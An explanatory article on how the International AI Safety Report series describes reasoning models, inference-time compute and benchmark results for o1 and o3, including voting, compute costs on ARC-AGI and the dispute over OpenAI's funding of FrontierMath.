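# How the International AI Safety Report treats reasoning models and inference-time compute

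## What are reasoning models, inference-time compute and the International AI Safety Report?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and generating images. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. About 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate experts who advise him. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

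Around the time of the International AI Safety Report's first edition, AI developers changed how they improve their models. For a decade, most of the gains had come from bigger training runs. Developers now also train models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and let them use more computing power on each answer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and the computing power they use while answering is called inference-time compute. The report, led by Yoshua Bengio, first described this change while it was still under way and has revised its account twice since the first edition.

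### From training to answering

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of numbers (the "weights") that together turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power, or "compute". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the first edition, gives the example of a model that receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and predicts the 501st. Early predictions are random. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, and the predictions improve over billions or trillions of examples. Good predictions depend on grammar, facts and some grasp of how one statement follows from another. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage uses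 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular habit of answering questions.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers may continue training the model on a chosen collection of examples, such as radiological images for a medical product. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones. For years the reward was based mostly on people comparing answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. That made chatbots helpful and pleasant to talk to. Reasoning models depend instead on rewards from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

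Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce output. The model produces its output piece by piece, each piece a little shorter than a word on average, and every piece takes another round of calculation. A hard question does not automatically get more calculation. If a model must answer at once, a one-line answer to a research problem takes about as much computing as a one-line answer naming the capital of France. Having the model write more before it answers adds calculation, and the model can also draw on what it has already written, much as a person uses scratch paper. These intermediate steps are called the "chain of thought".

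The 2026 edition illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning first answers that it is a sugar cube, then has to defend that answer line by line. Because a sugar cube is white, the model explains that it looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model goes through the clues first and considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rejects the pencil and the candle because height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use them, and settles on the coffee bean. Bengio and colleagues adapted both responses from real ones, but they chose the riddle as a teaching example, so it doesn't show how often the extra steps help. The reasoning model also probably misread one clue, even though it reached the right answer. Its chain of thought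 places the beans "high on a shelf", but the clue more likely refers to the plant they grow on.

Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. By 2024, researchers had found that telling an ordinary model to "think step-by-step" brought out abilities that a direct question did not, as Bengio mentions in the interim report. Users don't need to give a reasoning model this instruction, because post-training has taught it to produce long chains of thought by default and has made those chains better. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model.

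Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to the *International AI Safety Report*'s first Key Update (a short report between full editions) that "reasoning" and "think" describe an observable change in how models process information, namely longer step-by-step output before the answer. They take no position on whether the models reason in any deeper sense.

### Ways to spend more computing power on an answer

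One way to use more inference-time compute is to let a single chain of thought run longer. The model can then break the problem into more steps, recheck a calculation, or abandon an approach that isn't working. Each step builds on the text before it, so the model has to produce the steps in order, and the user waits longer for an answer. An early mistake can also make the later steps wrong unless the model catches it.

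Another is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and take a vote. Models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up in more than 10%. One attempt will probably fail, but out of 100 attempts, about 30 will give the right answer and no more than about 10 will give any other, so the vote almost always succeeds. If one wrong answer instead comes up in 40% of attempts, the vote goes to that answer, and more attempts only make this more certain. Voting therefore helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one.

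A checker removes that restriction. Here too the model makes many attempts, but a separate program or model examines them and picks one, so a single correct attempt can be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a success rate of one in twenty and 50 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is about 92%. A vote would be likely to miss that answer if any wrong answer were more common. The formula overstates the chance because attempts by the same model are never fully independent, and a gap in its knowledge tends to affect all of them. Success also depends on the checker. A set of tests can check computer code, and software can verify a formal mathematical proof step by step. The Key Update describes systems that pair such proof software with a general-purpose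 model. No comparable program exists for an essay or a medical opinion, and a second model acting as judge can be wrong in the same way as the first.

Separate attempts can run at the same time on different chips, so adding more increases the cost more than the waiting time. Fifty attempts cost roughly fifty times as much as one. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by taking a vote among the answers from many long chains of thought. A single long chain may also contain several attempts at the problem and a comparison between them.

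The terms vary between documents. In the chair's note, a two-page addition to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) uses "inference scaling" to mean improving performance by giving a model more computing power per problem. The 2026 edition calls this "inference-time scaling", and many researchers call inference-time compute "test-time compute". The January 2025 edition also uses a broader term, "inference-time enhancements", for anything that improves results after training without changing the underlying model. These include clever prompts, voting, long chains of thought, and "scaffolding", which is software around a model that gives it tools or guides it through a task. Scaffolding turns a model into an AI agent, a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision.

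Long chains of thought only partly fit that last definition. When a user prompts an unchanged model to produce one, it counts as an enhancement in the sense of the January 2025 edition. But a reasoning model produces them because of its training, which changes the model. A reasoning model's better score may therefore come from its new training, from the extra computing power it uses on each answer, or from both.

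### How training teaches a model to use a long chain of thought

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, each time writing out a chain of thought and then a final answer. The program checks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model.

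In its simplest form, the check covers only the final answer, not the steps leading to it. The model still learns to use those steps, because attempts that split the problem into parts or catch a mistake halfway through reach the right answer more often. Training therefore rewards these habits more often, and they become more common. Chains of thought get longer where extra steps help.

Because this training rewards only the final answer, developers don't have to pay experts to write out worked solutions. Bengio and colleagues' Key Update notes that rewarding correct solutions improves complex problem-solving without larger new datasets. One drawback is that a muddled derivation that reaches the right number by chance earns as much reward as a sound one. The method also needs a way to check answers, and automatic checks are common in mathematics and programming but rare in legal advice and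 historical judgement.

Reasoning models take additional computing power in training as well as in use, because the model has to write out a great many attempts to learn from.

### Who writes the reports, and under what rules

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair on 2 November, sets out the mandate. The countries at the summit agreed to support an independent international report on the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it and supplied a secretariat. The report was to summarise the best existing research and produce no new material. It was also to make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and no edition has made any. The writers can describe how strong the evidence for a risk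 is and what methods exist to reduce it, but governments decide what to do.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations; to senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers adopt comments where they think appropriate. Governments have no veto, and the report does not commit them to anything. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, or even those of Bengio, who bears final responsibility for it.

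Several companies whose models the reports assess also review the drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are among the industry reviewers of both full editions. OpenAI, which developed o1, is listed as a reviewer for 2026 but not for 2025.

In the interim report, Bengio explains that the field moves too fast for all the sources to be peer-reviewed. He instead gives criteria for a high-quality source, which include describing its methods clearly, pointing out their limitations and discussing objections in good faith. A company's announcement of a new model rarely meets all the criteria, but it may be almost the only source available in the first weeks after a launch.

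The main documents, with the point at which each stopped taking evidence where the writers give one, are these:

- May 2024: the interim report, by 75 experts, for the AI summit in Seoul.
- January 2025: the first full edition, by 96 experts. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) dates it to the 29th. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, nearly eight weeks earlier, and the chair's note deals with what happened in between, chiefly OpenAI's first test results for its o3 model.
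- October 2025: the first Key Update, on capabilities and what they imply for risks. Bengio's foreword gives the reason for such updates, that AI moves too quickly for one publication a year.
- November 2025: the second Key Update, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, cover technical safeguards and risk management.
- February 2026: the second full edition, by more than 100 experts, which PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced on the 3rd. It draws on evidence from before December 2025, and its scope is narrower than that of the first edition, with a focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

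### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence about reasoning models consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare models. The seven in the table come up repeatedly in the reports. They vary widely in difficulty, and how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. All seven use questions with definite answers or, for software, tests that a fix must pass. This makes them easy to mark and also similar to the problems on which developers train reasoning models.

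| Benchmark | What it asks | Who can solve it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems in school mathematics | Strong secondary-school students |
| AIME | A harder American mathematics competition, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | Elite secondary-school competitors |
| FrontierMath | Advanced problems that mathematicians wrote for the test, from undergraduate to research level | Trained mathematicians; for the hardest problems, specialists in the right branch |
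| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level | Scientists with doctoral training in the subject of the question |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract puzzles: find the rule behind a few example grids and apply it to a new one | Most people, without special training |
| SWE-bench Verified | Small to medium-sized problems from real software projects, each needing a working change to the code | Professional programmers |
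| Humanity's Last Exam | More than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects | Specialists, each in their own subject |

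## What did the January 2025 report say before o3?

The January 2025 report stopped taking evidence less than three months after OpenAI announced o1. o1 was the only prominent reasoning model it could assess, and much of its information about o1 came from OpenAI. The report also revised an account of improvements like o1's from the interim report, which came out four months before o1.

### The interim report's view in May 2024

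In the interim report, Bengio discussed chain-of-thought prompting mainly as a measurement problem. Testers see only how a model answers the questions they ask. If users later get better answers by asking for intermediate steps, the first tests underestimated the model. Tests can also overestimate a model that does well in one setting and fails in a slightly different one.

GPT-4 seemed to score 42.5% on MATH, but later work with the same model reached 84.3%, close to the score of expert human testers. Many techniques applied after training had raised a benchmark score more than five times the training compute would have, and some had raised it more than twenty times the compute would have. They cost so little compared with training a new model that small groups could use them too.

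Even so, Bengio did not expect computing power spent on answers to make up for a slowdown in training. He thought the two might slow down together, since researchers might also find fewer good post-training techniques if training runs grew more slowly. He attributed the growth in computing power for inference to the rising number of users. He also reported a general consensus that AI fell short of human ability at reasoning. Many researchers were trying to improve "system 2" reasoning, a term from psychology for slow, controlled, rule-based thought.

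In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for the growth in inference: developers were serving more systems to users, and they were letting systems use more computing power to get better results. They cited estimates that OpenAI spent $700,000 a day on running its models in 2023, and that running models accounted for 60% of the carbon emissions from Google's machine learning infrastructure as of 2022. These figures are poor evidence for the second reason, because both are older than o1 and had already appeared in the interim report as illustrations of growing use.

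### How much o1 improved on earlier models

The new evidence was stronger on test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than random guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024. That September, o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, reached 70%, matching people with a doctorate in the question's subject. The best score rose 16 points in eleven months, then 21 points in the next four. Bengio and colleagues attribute the second rise partly to o1-preview's long chain of thought.

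These scores come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports slightly higher scores, 50.6% for GPT-4o and 73.3% for o1-preview. The table gives more of OpenAI's published percentages. A "vote" takes the most common of 64 answers to each question.

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, vote | o1-preview, one answer | o1, one answer | o1, vote |
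|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | – | 85.5 | 94.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| GPQA physics | 59.5 | 68.6 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2 | 43.0 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| GPQA biology | 61.6 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

Bengio and colleagues also point to MATH, where AI systems scored around 5% in 2021 and o1 scored 94.8% three years later, level with a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of that gain didn't come from reasoning models. GPT-4 had already reached 84.3% with the help of techniques applied after training, and o1 scored about ten points higher with one answer per problem.

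The gains were also uneven. From GPT-4o to o1, single-answer scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 33 points in physics but by less than 8 in biology. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, OpenAI measured 88.0% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for o1. OpenAI's human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that depended on writing. OpenAI warned that beating experts on GPQA Diamond did not mean o1 was more capable than someone with a doctorate in every respect.

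Bengio and colleagues also recorded weaknesses, including a 17.5% fall in o1-preview's accuracy when researchers added irrelevant sentences to simple word problems. The best models in an evaluation of AI agents, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed nearly 40% of 77 tasks, about as many as people did with a 30-minute limit. The report gives only this one figure for the group, so it doesn't show whether o1's lead in mathematics carried over to longer practical work. Of seven difficult AI research tasks, o1 made partial progress on two.

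The January 2025 report misleadingly describes o1 as a system released in September 2024 and credits it with the high AIME score. OpenAI released o1-preview that month and was still preparing o1. With one answer per problem, o1-preview, the version the public could use, scored 30 points lower on AIME than o1.

### Where the 83% comes from

In their chapter on how developers build AI, Bengio and colleagues write that o1 scored 83% on qualifying exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. OpenAI (2024) made the same comparison in its product announcement for o1-preview but didn't say how it got either number. According to its technical post from the same day, o1 scored 83.3% on the exam, AIME, when a vote among 64 answers decided its response to each problem, and 74.4% when it gave a single answer.

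Voting therefore added about 9 of the 83 points, or a little over one question on a 15-question exam. It doesn't explain o1's lead, because GPT-4o's 13% also comes from a vote among 64 answers. With single answers, o1 scores 74% and GPT-4o scores 9%, so the gap shrinks only from 70 points to 65. (The body of OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's average as 12%, which matches neither figure in the appendix.) The 83% still doesn't show how well o1 does when a user asks it a question once, and it takes 64 times as many answers to produce.

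OpenAI also generated 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a trained scoring program. The top-ranked answers scored 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15. According to OpenAI, that score ranks among the top 500 students in the United States and is above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Bengio and colleagues repeat that o1 did well enough to qualify for that contest, but don't mention that OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem to get this score.

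Voting helped o1 much less on GPQA Diamond, where it added 0.7 points overall and slightly lowered the biology score. A likely reason is that GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so mistakes concentrate on a few wrong options, whereas on AIME they can spread across a thousand possible answers.

The number of attempts matters even more for a claim about programming. Bengio and colleagues mention medal-level performance at the International Olympiad in Informatics, citing OpenAI's post. OpenAI had trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 contest under the same conditions as the human competitors, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the system chose 50 using public tests, model-written tests and a scoring program. It earned 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile.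 Submitting candidates at random would have earned 156. The model passed the gold-medal threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, which raised its score to 362.

### What extra computing power buys

Scores for one model can't show how much improvement to expect from more compute, so Bengio and colleagues drew on research from before o1.

One source is a review of 16 ways to enhance a model after pre-training, which Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas published through Epoch AI in 2023. The enhancements generally took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and they improved capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute would. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used to pre-train leading models grows about fourfold a year, so a fivefold increase corresponds to roughly 14 months of growth.

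However, the 1% is only the cost of implementing an enhancement. Some enhancements, such as voting, are expensive to use even though they cost little to set up. The review was also done too early to include a model like o1.

Bengio and colleagues also cite two studies as evidence that capabilities rise approximately with the logarithm of inference-time compute, much as they do with training compute. On a logarithmic curve, multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same amount to a score. If going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 8 points, going from 10 to 100 adds another 8 but takes ten times as much additional compute.

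One of the two is *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which examined how far a developer can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, while keeping performance the same. A developer can train a small model on more data than is usual for its size, which uses training compute less efficiently but reduces the compute needed for each later answer. A developer can also use less training compute and recover the lost performance by sampling many answers and choosing among them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that techniques and subjects vary too much for precise numbers. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about a factor of ten in compute.

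The other study is "Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" (2024). In it, Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar compared using more computing power per answer with using a larger model. They found that the extra computing power can be more effective when researchers use it well, though not necessarily in every case.

Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate is related to the logarithmic claim. Suppose a score *S* depends on training compute *T* and inference-time compute *I* as follows, where *a* and *b* are constants:

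$$S = a\log_{10}T + b\log_{10}I$$

Cutting *T* to a tenth then lowers the score by *a* points. To win them back, the developer has to multiply *I* by

$$10^{a/b}.$$

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the two authors' estimate at 10 to 100 times more inference for a tenfold saving in training. That means *a/b* is between 1 and 2, and a tenfold increase in inference-time compute is worth a threefold to tenfold increase in training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same range in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If training compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes 10 to 20 months.

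MIRI also compared the estimate with results on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces), while the others needed 111,300. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within the range.

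This evidence doesn't show that the exchange can continue indefinitely. The rule of thumb covers about one factor of ten per technique, and a percentage score can't follow a logarithmic curve past 100. Bengio and colleagues infer from the two studies, which predate o1, and from o1's success that inference-time compute "might be a general-purpose lever" for raising the capabilities of an existing system, simply by letting it write a much longer chain of thought. That seems a reasonable guess, but it extends results on sampling and choosing among answers to longer reasoning. The direct evidence for longer reasoning was OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME scores, which covers one model on one exam.

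The report adds that the approach raises costs, which its chart of falling prices can obscure. The chart compares models by how many words they generate per dollar, and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, looks cheap for its level of performance. But many of those words belong to a chain of thought that users cannot see, so users probably receive fewer words per dollar than the chart suggests, as a note under it explains.

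### An enhancement or a new kind of training?

The idea that inference-time enhancements can improve existing systems depends on what kind of advance o1 was, and Bengio and colleagues describe o1 inconsistently. They give its long chain of thought as an example of an inference-time enhancement, which by their definition leaves the model unchanged. They count these enhancements as part of system integration, the stage at which developers combine a finished model with other software. But they also introduce o1 as an advance in system integration with "more advanced scaffolding and training methods", and training changes the model.

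Yet in the key points at the start of the same chapter, the report credits fine-tuning, which is further training. Later, in a passage on AI-generated training data, it says that o1 improved largely by learning from its own chains of thought, including which paths had succeeded and which had failed. This kind of learning changes the model's weights.

OpenAI's description fits the training account better. The company says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to change approach when one isn't working, and that performance rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. *OpenAI o1 Results*, from ARC Prize, which runs a competition on the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes o1 as applying chain of thought during training as well as in use. *o1 A Technical Primer*, an essay that weighs four hypotheses about how o1 works, concludes that training has made the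 model better at searching within its own chain of thought, without a separate search program to guide it through possible solutions. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but if it is right, scaffolding had little to do with o1's gains.

The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If long chains of thought leave the model unchanged, anyone who runs an existing model can get better results by paying for longer answers. Both old and new models could then improve at any time after release, limited mainly by the budget for each question. If the ability comes from training, users have to wait for a new model, and progress depends on how much reinforcement learning developers can afford and whether they have enough problems with checkable answers. Progress would probably also be faster in some subjects than in others. Bengio and colleagues report that training on AI-generated data had mostly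 succeeded where a program can check the output, but they were unsure about fields like medical research, where checking a result can take months or years of experiments.

OpenAI's scores are evidence against the simple form of the first account. Sampling 64 answers from GPT-4o instead of one raised its AIME score by 4 points, while a single answer from o1-preview scored 35 points higher than a single answer from GPT-4o. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because o1-preview's answer includes a long chain of thought and so also uses more computing power. But it suggests that sampling more answers from an ordinary model was no substitute for training a model to use the extra computing power.

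The distinction also affects who benefits. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for governance depend crucially on whether developers use the extra inference to give customers better answers or to train models inside the laboratory. In the second case, the laboratory pays for long chains of thought during development, and outsiders see the result only when the next model comes out.

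### The judgment on future progress

In the key points of the chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues call inference scaling a "potentially more effective additional scaling approach". In the main text, they write that it could overcome earlier limitations or "serve as an alternative if the returns from traditional scaling diminish significantly".

The report doesn't specify what "more effective" means, and the studies it cites allow more than one reading. If training and inference compute are increased by the same factor, inference looks somewhat less effective, since ten times more inference compute helps at most as much as ten times more training compute. But increasing inference compute can cost far less. For example, if training cost $100 million and answering a set of important questions cost $1 million, multiplying the training budget by ten would cost another $900 million,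 while multiplying the budget for answers by ten would cost another $9 million. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows, because a developer pays for training once and for inference every time. Inference scaling therefore looks most attractive for a small number of valuable problems, such as those in research, and least attractive for a free chatbot with millions of users.

The second statement is conditional, and Bengio and colleagues did not claim that its condition had been met. They wrote that, despite news reports, nobody had scientifically established a breakdown of the main scaling laws (the observed relationships between a model's resources and its performance). They also thought it likely that training runs could keep growing. On the trend at the time, the largest run would use about 100 times more compute by the end of 2026 than the largest of 2023, and 10,000 times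 more by 2030. Inference scaling could increase total compute use further.

However, it had little effect on their numbers. The chapter gives annual growth rates for pre-training compute, training data, energy used in training, and the efficiency of training methods and of hardware, but none for the compute a model uses per answer. They also kept their overall forecast from May 2024 that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years.

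## What did the chair's note say about o3, and how strong was its evidence?

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after Bengio and colleagues stopped taking evidence for the January 2025 report. Bengio put the chair's note, written in his own name, in front of the text rather than reopening it. A dagger beside the first key finding, on how fast capabilities have grown, refers readers to the note. Bengio asks readers of the risk chapters to keep in mind that AI has gained capabilities since the writers finished those chapters.

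The chair had little evidence, because OpenAI had shown some charts in a half-hour video but hadn't released the model. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) covered the video as it went out. Researchers could apply to run safety tests, and everyone else would have to wait until some time after the end of January. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, eleven weeks after the report came out.

### What Bengio claimed

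Bengio writes that o3 did much better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that on some of them it beat many, but not all, human experts. He calls its result on one test, ARC-AGI, a breakthrough because he and many other experts had until recently thought the test "was out of reach". He immediately adds that there was no public information about how o3 performed in real use, particularly on open-ended tasks.

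He forecasts from these scores that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", because inference scaling may help overcome earlier limitations. This view of inference scaling is more optimistic than the main text's, which treated it partly as a fallback in case traditional scaling faltered. He acknowledges that it generally makes models more expensive to use, but cites R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers are bringing the costs down. The scores matter for several of the report's risks, from cyberattacks to energy use, but he had no evidence of o3's real-world effects and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

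A chart accompanying the note plots the scores of well-known models from June 2023 to December 2024 on tests that include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME and SWE-bench, with shading to mark o3's lead over earlier models. The caption warns that some recent models, including o3, benefited from better scaffolding and more computing power at test time. It doesn't say how much computing power they used, which matters a great deal for o3.

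OpenAI's own charts also may not have compared the two models on equal terms. On AIME 2024, o3 scored 96.7% and o1 scored 83.3%. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 87.7% and 78.0%. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates competitors much as chess players are rated, o3 reached 2727 and o1 reached 1891. The two percentages for o1 are identical to those it got in September from a vote among 64 answers, so OpenAI was probably showing o1 at its best. Willison's record doesn't show whether o3's scores also came from a vote. If o3 gave single answers, a fair comparison with o1's single answers would widen its lead, on AIME from 13 points to 22.

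### Two scores on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, was the only outside body to publish its own test of o3 alongside the announcement. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which the foundation keeps unpublished to check whether a model has only learned the public ones. OpenAI chose how much computing power each run used.

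| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute, as the January report suggested it roughly does, the gain for each tenfold increase is

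$$\frac{87.5-75.7}{\log_{10}172}\approx\frac{11.8}{2.24}\approx 5.3\ \text{points}.$$

Two measurements can't show that the relationship is logarithmic, since curves of almost any shape can pass through two points. Gains near the top of the scale also look small when expressed as the percentage of puzzles solved. The larger run cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but each additional solved puzzle cost about $38,000, based on the costs in the table.

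Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing power went to more attempts rather than longer chains of thought. Since attempts can run side by side, the larger run took only about 11 times as long. The 5.3-point gain came from making more attempts and choosing among them, and it doesn't show what o3 would gain from thinking for longer. ARC Prize doesn't explain how the system chose among its attempts.

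The cost figures are less reliable than the compute figures because nobody outside OpenAI knew what running the model cost. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by another model's price, and it twice changed which model's price it used. In December 2024, it put a smaller run on 400 public puzzles at $6,677, or about $17 each, and gave no cost for the larger run (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). In March 2025, it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, and Data Phoenix reported the new estimate for the smaller run as around $200 a puzzle. The figures in the table date from December 2025 and use the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so on the latest estimate o3 cost about five times as much as a person in the smaller run and 900 times as much in the larger.

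OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, and gave no further details. That set did not include the 100 test puzzles, so o3 hadn't been trained on their answers. But it had been trained on puzzles of the same kind, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. So nobody could tell how much of the 75.7% score came from a general improvement in reasoning and how much from training on similar puzzles.

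François Chollet, who created the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, was nevertheless as impressed as Bengio. General-purpose models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and the best setting of o1 had reached 32%. But simple programs that tried one possible rule after another could have reached up to 50% years earlier, and a large combination of entries to ARC Prize's own competition had reached 81% on another hidden set of puzzles. So the test had been out of reach for general-purpose models in particular, the kind Bengio's report covers. Bengio's note leaves out Chollet's observation that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and his prediction that it might score below 30% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, on which he expected a smart person to score above 95%.

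Computing power per answer can explain only part of the jump from o1. Even o3's smaller run beat o1's best score by almost 44 points. If each tenfold increase in compute added 5.3 points, closing that gap with compute alone would take more than a hundred million times as much. The curve may well be steeper at lower scores, so that number shouldn't be taken literally, but training very likely explains much of the jump. When OpenAI released o3, it said that it had raised both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer by about a factor of ten. Chollet similarly argued that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4.

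### The FrontierMath score and who paid for the test

OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while other models had solved less than 2%. The score had become controversial by the time Bengio's note came out. Fortune (2025) reported on 21 January, eight days before the report appeared, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the explanation, so nobody had used it to check the December score. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing who was paying. Epoch AI asked for permission before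 launching the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that most of them had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them. Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

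A developer with access to the answers could train on them, in breach of such an agreement. Even without training on them, it could try several ways of running its model and announce the one that scored highest. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a later result offers some reassurance. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 especially hard problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* in two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see, and three were among the 28 whose solutions it could. If access had helped, one would expect a higher success rate on the 28. But these numbers are small and come from a different model and harder problems, so they can't settle what happened with o3.

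The way OpenAI ran the test probably explains more. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that the December announcement of o3 contained two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He didn't know what produced the higher score, but suggested extreme amounts of compute, tools, scaffolding or a majority vote, and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that level of performance. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, which is in line with the lower December score.

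The conditions differed in other ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI ran its tests without Epoch AI's involvement and used 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI may also have had better scaffolding and used more compute. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old one. The earlier limit may have lowered o3's score.

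Both scores also come from an old, flawed version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that errors affected 42% of the problems, and that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A wrong answer key marks a correct solution as a failure, so o3 may have solved more problems than either score suggests. Both scores are therefore best read as rough indications.

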